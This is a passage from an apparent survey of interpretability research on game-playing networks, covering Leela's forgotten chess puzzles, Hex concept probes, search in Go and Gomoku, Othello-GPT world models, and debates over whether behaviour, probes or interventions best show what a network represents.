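They also compared the readings using the training loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the moves weighted most heavily by the search. If the search put all its weight on one move, the loss would be −ln(p), where p is the network's probability for that move. In the example, this simplified loss would rise from −ln(0.306) = 1.18 after the fourteenth layer to −ln(0.058) = 2.85 after the last. The average loss rose from 1.72 to 2.22 over all forgotten puzzles and fell from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved puzzles.

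The target therefore does not favour the wrong move in these puzzles, which rules out the simplest explanation based on the objective. Training could still be the cause. The puzzle positions probably never occurred in training, and a network that minimises its average loss can learn a tendency that works in most positions but fails in a few unfamiliar ones. Sandmann and colleagues prefer this explanation. Their search also used the finished network, and the targets from earlier in training may have been less accurate.

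The comparison between forgotten and solved puzzles also needs caution, because puzzles are grouped by the network's final output. Even random changes in the last layer would look harmful in puzzles selected because the final move was wrong, and helpful in puzzles selected because it was right. The evidence that the changes are systematic comes instead from the quiet replacement moves and the steering results.

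### What the last layer costs and gains

Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search the full engine needs to recover a forgotten solution. They compared the ordinary engine with a version that takes its move probabilities from the fourteenth layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move. When the engine examines only one position, it plays the network's top choice.

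| Puzzles | Probabilities taken from | 1 position | 8 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | fourteenth layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | last layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Solved | fourteenth layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Without search, taking the move from the fourteenth layer would recover about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 solved ones. The last layer's benefit is clearer in ordinary play, where it adds about 600 rating points, even though it suppresses some winning sacrifices.

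Search can recover the solution because the network's estimate of the solver's winning chance rises after the correct first move. In the forgotten puzzles, the estimate averages 21.6% before that move and 75.6% after it. In the example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

The low estimate before the move seems to reflect the moves the network is likely to play. Sandmann and colleagues weighted the estimate after each legal move by that move's probability and got an average of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The correct move had an average probability of 16.9% and led to an estimated winning chance of 75.7%, so it contributed 12.8 percentage points (16.9% × 75.7%), more than half of the total.

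*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that low winning estimates show the network has not found the checkmate. The estimate averages 63.0% in the solved puzzles, compared with about 40% in that post's composed problems. This difference would be expected if the network finds the winning line more often in the solved puzzles, although the two sets also differ in other ways. But most of the forgotten puzzles combine a low estimate with signs of look-ahead, so a low estimate alone can't show that look-ahead is absent.

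## When play improves before probes detect the concept: Hex

In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network's activations pointed to a winning move that the network did not play. The opposite disagreement occurred in Hex. Lovering and colleagues tested one Hex agent at 21 points during training and found that it began to use concepts such as the bridge in play before probes detected them in its network.

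The agent follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that combines a network with tree search and learns by playing against itself. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search examines 64 positions before each move. By the end of training, it won 92% of its games as black against MoHex, a program that had won computer Hex championships.

### Nine concepts and two tests

The nine concepts are patterns that human players look for. Four, including the bridge, are shapes in the middle of the board that give a player several ways to connect pieces. One guarantees a connection to an edge, and two affect who wins a ladder, which is a run of forced moves along an edge. The other two are dead cells and captured cells, which aren't worth a move. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

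Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the concept and some without, and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they shuffled the cells, using the same random rearrangement for every board. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original but makes no sense in Hex. They subtracted the probes' accuracy on shuffled boards from their accuracy on real ones. The network has no built-in record of which cells are neighbours, so the two accuracies should be about equal before the network is trained, and the difference afterwards reflects what training has added.

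The behavioural test for the bridge starts just after the opponent has played in one of its two cells, and the agent wins only if it takes the other cell. Dead and captured cells have no single right move, so the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled those cells.

The behavioural scores began to rise about halfway through training. The probe scores began to rise later, and both had levelled off by the end. The two ladder concepts were exceptions. The probes detected them easily, perhaps because ladders occur along the edges and take fewer forms.

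### What the search contributes

Lovering and colleagues conclude that the tree search finds a concept before the network learns it. This is plausible because the Hex network, like Leela's, learns to imitate the search during training. If the search keeps finding that one kind of reply wins, the network gradually learns to propose that kind of reply itself.

On this account, the behavioural tests measured the network and the search together, while the probes measured only the network. The agent can therefore play the bridge correctly even if the network does not represent it. The same distinction matters in chess, where Sandmann and colleagues found that search recovers nearly all the winning moves that Leela's network overrides.

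In Go, a network can even receive the knowledge as input. A Go ladder is a long chase across the board in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes ladders as a known weakness of Go programs and reports that KataGo overcomes it with a hand-written ladder module. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo's network receives ladder information as part of its input. A probe that detected ladders in the network's activations might only be recovering what the module had supplied.

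The most direct evidence for the search-first account comes from the behavioural tests rather than the probes. The agent began to pass these tests with search before the network began to pass them on its own.

But the search can't have found the bridge on its own. Its rules stay the same throughout training, and in the bridge test it only has to try the right cell once to detect that the game is won. Yet the agent's scores didn't rise until halfway through training. Only the network had changed by then. It guides the search and evaluates the positions the search reaches, so it must have learned something useful before the probe scores improved.

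Lovering and colleagues call this "pre-conceptual" information. Their more lenient measure, the share of boards on which the correct move scored more than one standard deviation above the average move, rose earlier than the pass rates. The network apparently did not learn the layout of the board first, since its first layer began to treat neighbouring cells as similar only after the agent's play had started to improve.

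### Other explanations for the delay

Which score improves first depends partly on how one defines the start of improvement. Lovering and colleagues used a threshold of 5%. Suppose that over the same stretch of training, the pass rate climbs steadily from 0% to 100% and the probe score climbs steadily by 20 points. The pass rate gains five points after a twentieth of that stretch, but the probe score takes a quarter of it. The pass rate is also noisy because it is measured on just 100 boards. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate will typically be off by about three points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a delay that appeared for most of the concepts, but the scores' different ranges could explain some of it.

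The tests also use different boards. The agent can pass the behavioural test by recognising a chain that needs one more piece, while the probe has to detect bridges that are still intact. An agent could easily learn to recognise such a chain before it learns to represent intact bridges.

The probes may also have been too insensitive. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen, although the reconstructed positions showed that the numbers still contained this information. A non-linear probe tracked it better. The Hex probes were also linear, so they may have missed concepts that the network encoded non-linearly. The problem is probably milder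 in Hex, because each layer has 512 neurons for a board of 81 cells.

Probes also look only for concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations and taught them to four grandmasters. A Hex network could similarly rely on a pattern of its own that covers bridges and other shapes.

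Even without tree search, play can improve without a matching improvement in probe scores. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* trained language models to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models using the same answer format. Yet in the middle layer of the best model, training barely changed probe scores for the strategic situation (such as whether a player must block) or for recognising rotated or reflected boards.

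Patching suggests that the choice of move depends on later layers. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied late-layer activations from one board into a run on the other. The model then chose the first board's best move in 66 cases, up from 10 without patching. The same patch at three earlier layers had no effect. The models write out their reasoning before they move. The probes read the activations before that reasoning begins, so they could miss anything the models work out while reasoning.

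### Later comparisons in chess and Go

Studies of other games do not establish whether behaviour or concepts generally develop first. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that AlphaZero largely learned the value of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, while its opening preferences developed between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. In chess, then, the concept seems to come before the behaviour. But choosing an opening takes much more than knowing what the pieces are worth, so this result does not contradict the one in Hex.

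Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared two Go networks on circular groups, long rings of stones whose survival Go programs often misjudge. They gave each network an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. They also had each network play 720 games against a program designed to exploit the weakness. The attack succeeded 24% of the time against the network with the smaller prediction error (1.07) and 70% of the time against the other (2.58). Play and internal readings therefore agreed, but a comparison of two finished networks can't show which improves first.

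For ladders, Ju and colleagues report only probe accuracy, which was 59% for one network and 80% for the other. They counted uncertain predictions as errors, so the 59% should not be compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Without a matching test of play, it is unknown whether the network with the higher probe score also makes better ladder moves.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, separated what a network learns from what its search supplies. They trained small agents to play Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row. The agents always used an ordinary search, which a hand-written module could restrict to moves that deal with an immediate threat. The researchers switched this module on or off independently in training and testing. The table shows how often the agents answered a threat correctly.

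| Game | Module during training | Module off during testing | Module on during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | off | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku | on | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | off | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go | on | 33.8% | 99.6% |

The scores in the last column are near 100% by design, because the module allows almost no replies except correct ones. Adding it raised the score of the Go agent trained without it from 0.6% to 99.4%, with no change to the agent's network. Judging the network by this agent's play would credit it with a skill that comes entirely from the module.

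Scores from tests with the module turned off support the second half of the Hex account, that a network absorbs some of what its search finds. But this learning may be narrow. In one Gomoku run, training with the module improved responses by 17.3 points on familiar kinds of threat and by only 1.3 points on new ones.

The Gomoku results also suggest how play could improve before a probe score does. Training with the module raised the total probability that the network gave to good tactical moves only from 2.5% to 3.4%, yet the agent answered nearly twice as many threats because the ordinary search amplified a small change in the network's ranking of moves. Something similar could have happened in Hex, although Li, Guo and colleagues did not examine their networks' internal representations.

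### Pointless moves

At the end of training, the Hex agent still made a pointless move in about 25% of the tests for dead and captured cells. It may fail to detect that these moves are pointless, or it may have no incentive to avoid them. Training rewards the agent for winning but not for winning quickly, so a wasted move does not reduce its reward once the win is secure.

Lovering and colleagues think the agent probably had no reason to use the concept. In one game they analysed by hand, it preferred a move that prolonged the game over one that won immediately, and it valued both at more than 0.98. Pass rates for the other concepts were also lower in positions where the reply was not forced. The agent evidently doesn't always use a concept when doing so makes little difference to the result.

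The test for pointless moves is unforced, so its results are not comparable with those for the bridge. It also covers a whole continuation rather than a single move. If the agent made ten moves in each continuation, a 2.8% chance of a pointless move each time would make it fail about a quarter of the tests.

Both explanations could be true. If wasted moves in won positions never change the result, training does little to teach the network to detect dead cells there.

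A useful experiment would vary how much a wasted move matters. In a close position, filling a dead cell amounts to skipping a turn, which can lose the game. If the agent still filled dead cells in such positions, it would probably be failing to detect them. If it stopped, indifference would become a more likely explanation for why it fills them elsewhere, but it might have found a better move without noticing that the cell was dead.

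A chess study, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), suggests a way to find out whether the network has the information. It examined Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players of a given rating. Maia-2 plays badly when given a low rating because it learned to reproduce weak players' mistakes. The researchers selected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Linear probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whatever the rating.

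Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, using a separate copy for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have been supplying most of what the final layer needed to find the better moves.

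Researchers could apply the same method to the Hex agent by freezing all but the network's final layer, retraining that layer to win as quickly as possible, and testing the network without search on patterns of dead cells that were absent from the retraining. They would repeat this with an untrained network, because the final layer might learn to avoid dead cells from traces of the input alone. If pointless moves largely disappeared only in the trained network, it probably already had the information, but its original training had not rewarded using it.

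Even then, the retrained layer might avoid dead cells only because they never lie on the shortest winning path. An intervention could test this by changing the activations so that a probe classifies a dead cell as live, then checking whether the network becomes more likely to play there. Lovering and colleagues did not run this kind of intervention.

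## Arguments about which evidence should prevail

When a network's play and its activations provide conflicting evidence about what it represents, researchers disagree about which evidence should prevail. Some prioritise behaviour, some the information a probe can decode, and some the information the network uses.

### Behaviour decides

1. A network represents the board if, and only if, it acts correctly across the situations in which the correct action depends on the board.
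2. Ordinary test games cover few of these situations. Strict tests, such as forced detours and adversarial games, cover many more.
3. Networks with nearly perfect averages fail the strict tests.
4. Therefore, these networks do not represent the board, or represent it only in part.

The first premise is attractive because a world model, here an internal representation of the game's state, should help a network in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues defend a version of it using the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. Each method does well only where its way of extrapolating from limited data fits the problem, so how a network extrapolates should reveal what it has learned. The researchers trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they fine-tuned it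 to output the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

Their kind of test also avoids a weakness of probes. It depends only on whether two positions are the same, so its result doesn't change if researchers label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

One objection to behavioural tests is that correct action may not require a representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the moves in a table. They find it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Such a table is feasible because tic-tac-toe has fewer than a million possible move sequences, but no table could cover chess. In a large game, passing strict tests is therefore good evidence of something better than memorisation.

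The "only if" half of the premise is harder to defend because, as Beckmann and colleagues write, behaviour "underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it". A missing map, a misread position and an overriding preference can all lead to the same bad move. The taxi models trained on shortest routes had poor maps, the one trained on random walks had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, and Leela's network dropped winning moves that its middle layers favoured.

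A defender of the argument can reply that this makes it impossible to refute the claim that the network has a world model. Whatever mistake the network makes, advocates of the claim can say that it has a perfect model and failed to use it correctly.

Researchers should accept an excuse for a network's failures only if it predicts which cases will fail and a targeted change repairs them. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes the second condition precise. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher should change the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun, without altering other information. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

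The explanation for the taxi model's errors meets this standard fairly well. It predicts failures late in a ride and far from the destination, four kinds of error account for 93.5% of the illegal turns, and correcting the position signal prevents many of these turns. The explanation for Leela's network is weaker, because steering the network away from caution also led it to solve puzzles that no layer had solved.

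A successful repair shows only that the layers after the edit work. If correcting the network's representation of the board at the fifth layer makes its move legal, the later layers can turn a correct board into a legal move. The fault then lies in the layers that should have produced the correct board, and it remains when the network runs without the edit.

Some failures also involve no mistake about the board, such as misapplying the rule for pinned pieces. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The targeted change must therefore match the explanation offered for the failure. If that explanation is a preference, the experimenter must weaken the preference, and correcting the network's representation of the board should have no effect.

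### Decoding decides

1. A simple probe reads the board accurately from the activations in new positions.
2. The same kind of probe cannot do so from simple features of the moves.
3. Therefore, the network did much of the work of turning moves into a board.
4. Training would not have produced such an elaborate computation unless it helped the network's predictions.
5. Therefore, the network represents the board, even if it sometimes plays badly.

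The first three steps are sound if the baselines are good. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have a similar requirement, since they define a world model as "learned" if no simple function of the input yields it. Garg's floor for Othello makes this condition a matter of degree, and Othello-GPT scores well above that floor.

They also ask whether the model is "emergent", meaning that no simple function of the output yields it either. This excludes representations that the task itself requires. Othello-GPT passes because its task is to predict moves, and many different boards permit the same moves. The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained jointly with a board probe fail because their training explicitly rewarded making the board readable. The near-perfect accuracy of those probes is therefore weak evidence of what predicting moves requires.

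The fourth step is weak because the network may not use the decoded board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network in which one part of the activations contains a world model but the later layers use only the other part. They add that when a layer has many activations, some linear map will probably pick out some simple aspect of the world whether or not the network uses it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that a strong statistical link between a state and a property does not make the state a representation of that property.

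The taxi model is a real example of the gap. A linear readout of its position codes predicts the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 for latitude in an untrained network. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this layout.

One could defend the fourth step by limiting it to properties that take a lot of computation. A network might encode latitude as a by-product of something else, but it is unlikely to keep track of 64 squares through every flip by accident. That is a fair reason to expect the network to use its record of the board, but such expectations can be wrong. The taxi model trained on shortest routes made limited use of a position that was easy to decode.

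### Use decides

The third argument comes from the philosophy of mind, where some accounts hold that an internal structure represents an external one partly by mirroring it. A street map does this, since the relations between its points match the relations between places. Shea (2014), in *Exploited Isomorphism and Structural Representation*, argues that mirroring is far too common to be enough. A structure also has to be used in a way that relies on the match. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to neural networks and divides use into two conditions. For a board game, the argument runs as follows:

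1. The structure of the activations corresponds to the structure of the board.
2. Later layers respond to that structure (causal sensitivity).
3. The network succeeds at its task because the structure matches the actual board (success relevance).
4. A structure that meets these conditions represents the board.

Two examples show why both conditions on use matter. The colours of neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours, so they represent nothing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to those patterns, but the match with the asteroids does not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

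Williams also warns that a correspondence with one structure can be a side effect of a correspondence with another. In Othello, the obvious alternative to the board is the set of legal moves, which Vafa and colleagues suspect their networks use to generalise. The edits to Othello-GPT are evidence against legal moves as a full account. Adding the same direction to the network's activations to flip a given disc has the right effect in many positions, even though the moves that the flip makes legal depend on the surrounding discs. The later layers must therefore combine information about the edited disc with information about other discs, which a list of legal moves would not provide.

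Li, Viégas and Wattenberg express the causal condition as an equation. Let z be the activations at a middle layer. Then the board is causal if

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

On the left of the equation, f₂ runs the remaining layers and h lists the moves the network favours. On the right, the probe g decodes the board and φ₂ applies the rules to list the legal moves. The equation requires the two lists to match, at least approximately.

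In ordinary positions, a match between the two lists is little evidence that the network uses its board representation, because both lists will equal the true list of legal moves even if the network plays legally without using an accurate board it contains. The test becomes informative when z is a set of activations that no real game would produce. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend including such cases, as the Othello experiments did by editing activations to represent unreachable boards.

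A further problem is that success relevance depends on the network's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków before most people have heard the news. A language model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gets the fact wrong but predicts the text correctly. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues from training history that pretrained language models represent statistics about which words occur together.

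There is little reason for this worry when Othello-GPT is trained on random legal games. Every legal move in those games is equally likely, so the probability of each next move depends only on the board. The worry is more serious when the model is trained on championship games, because it can also improve its predictions by learning players' habits.

### How interventions can mislead

The third argument relies on interventions, but an intervention can create a dependence that the network normally lacks. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", but no later layer reads it. Another activation, b, is 0 in every real position, but a later layer multiplies it by 3 to score a move. A probe that adds a and b is always right, because b contributes nothing. To flip the disc from "mine" to "yours", the experimenter subtracts 2 from both:

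| | a | b | Probe (a + b) | Move score (3b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real position, disc is "mine" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the edit | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Real position, disc is "yours" | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The edit lowers the move's score by 6, as if the network relied on the disc, but the score is the same in both real positions. Copying both activations from a real position would expose the error, but the experimenter could then no longer test boards that never occur in real games.

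Harding also proposes checking that the edit leaves the readings of probes for other properties almost unchanged and that the output changes in the expected way. If an edit removes information about whether a noun is singular or plural, a model that gave "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% should now give them roughly equal probabilities. If it switches to "was" instead, the edit has disturbed something else. Random edits of the same size provide a further comparison.

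The Othello edits do well on the second check. A normally inactive pathway could easily change the network's moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves on many different altered boards. It is easier to object that steering Leela's network towards bolder moves relies on such a pathway.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper difficulty by examining a method that tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The experimenter trains a reversible map that transforms a layer's activations, replaces part of the transformed activations with the corresponding part from another input, and then reverses the map. The algorithm fits if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

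They prove that if the map can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as written texts and lists of moves are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can follow the order of the layers.
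- The network solves the task.

In their experiments, a fit did not require even the last of these. They used sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and the language model has to supply the recipient's name. With non-linear maps, an algorithm for this task fitted randomly initialised models perfectly. For the largest model they tested, an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect fit throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete.

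A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence if the experimenter's map was powerful enough to supply the algorithm. This problem applies much less to the Othello edits, because the experimenters trained their probes only to recognise discs and checked the moves separately, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the desired outputs. One set of Othello edits also involved only adding a direction to the network's activations.

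The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it had not been trained on, the fit was poor. Requiring edits to work in unfamiliar positions is therefore a good safeguard, although some of the team's non-linear maps did work on new examples of a familiar kind.

No one has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that critics have found linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in their language experiment but admit they cannot formally justify this. Anyone who claims that a network uses the board should therefore state what kind of map the experimenters allowed.

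### Matching claims to evidence

Much of the dispute disappears once the claims are separated. The claims that a network will not play illegal moves and that it will play the moves it finds are about every position, so one clear counterexample refutes them. The claims that it represents the board, uses that representation or looks ahead are usually about what it can do, or what it does in many positions, so refuting them takes a systematic result from inside the network rather than a single bad move.

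| Claim | Evidence that can refute it | Evidence that can only support it |
|---|---|---|
| Will not play illegal moves | one illegal move after a legal sequence | legal play in any number of tests, an accurate board probe |
| Holds the board | probes that do no better than the floor, but only for the labels, layers and probe types tested | probes well above the floor in new positions, coherent play |
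| Uses the board | edits that change the decoded board at early and middle layers but leave the moves as they were | accurate probes, legal play, edits after which the moves follow the rules |
| Looks ahead | removing information about later moves has no effect where the right choice depends on them | solved puzzles, gains from extra thinking time, probes that predict later moves, removals that do change the choice |
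| Will play what it finds | one position in which the network finds a move by look-ahead and plays another | frequent agreement between middle layers and the final move |

An edit that has no effect refutes the claim that a network "uses the board" or "looks ahead" only if the experimenters have shown that their method can detect use of the information when it exists, for instance by making the same edit work in another network. Otherwise the edit may have come too late or missed a second copy of the information. Successful edits are the strongest support for these two claims, but only for positions like those tested.

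Only the first row matters to a company that needs a program never to make an illegal move. The other rows matter to someone who wants to explain a failure, repair it or predict what the network will do in a new kind of position.

### An invented case

Suppose researchers train a move-sequence model on Othello games between strong players and obtain these results:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
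| Legal first choices | 99,980 of 100,000 | none |
| Squares a linear probe labels correctly | 97% | floor: 82% |
| Average errors against the altered board after flipping one disc | 0.3 | no edit: 2.6; random edit: 2.5 |
| Solved puzzles lost after removing information about a later move | 280 of 700 | random removal: 35 of 700 |
| Unsolved puzzles in which the right move led at a middle layer but lost that lead after the same removal | 54 of 120 | random removal: 12 of 120 |

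The 20 illegal moves and the 97% decoding result are compatible when each claim is considered separately. Someone who thinks behavioural evidence should prevail could consider only the illegal moves, while someone who favours decoding could consider only the 97%.

The 20 illegal moves refute the claim that the model never plays one. The probe closes (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 83%, of the gap between 0.82 and perfect accuracy, so the model has a good but imperfect representation of the board, with about two wrong squares out of 64. The disc flips are strong evidence that it uses this representation. The model also looks ahead in some puzzles. After allowing for the random removals, it depended on information about the later move in about (280 − 35) / 700, or 35%, of the puzzles it solved. The other 65% are undecided because the information may have travelled by another route. The last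 row suggests that look-ahead had put the right move first in roughly 42 of the unsolved puzzles, but the model played a different move.

Suppose an adversary provokes 300 illegal moves from the model, and the model's defenders say it misread the board. They predict that most misreadings will follow moves that flip discs in three or more directions. The prediction holds in new games, where the model plays illegally in 80 of 1,000 positions after such moves and in 8 of 1,000 other positions.

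Next, they decode the board before each of the 300 illegal moves and find an error on a relevant square in 200 cases. Correcting those squares at a middle layer produces a legal move in 150 of the 200, compared with 20 for random edits of the same size. These board errors therefore account for about (150 − 20) / 300, or 43%, of the illegal moves. In the other 100 cases the relevant squares were already correct, so something else must have caused the illegal move, perhaps how the model applies the rules.

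If the corrections had produced only 25 legal moves, barely more than the random edits did, the defenders would have had to give up the excuse, even though their prediction about where the failures occur was right.
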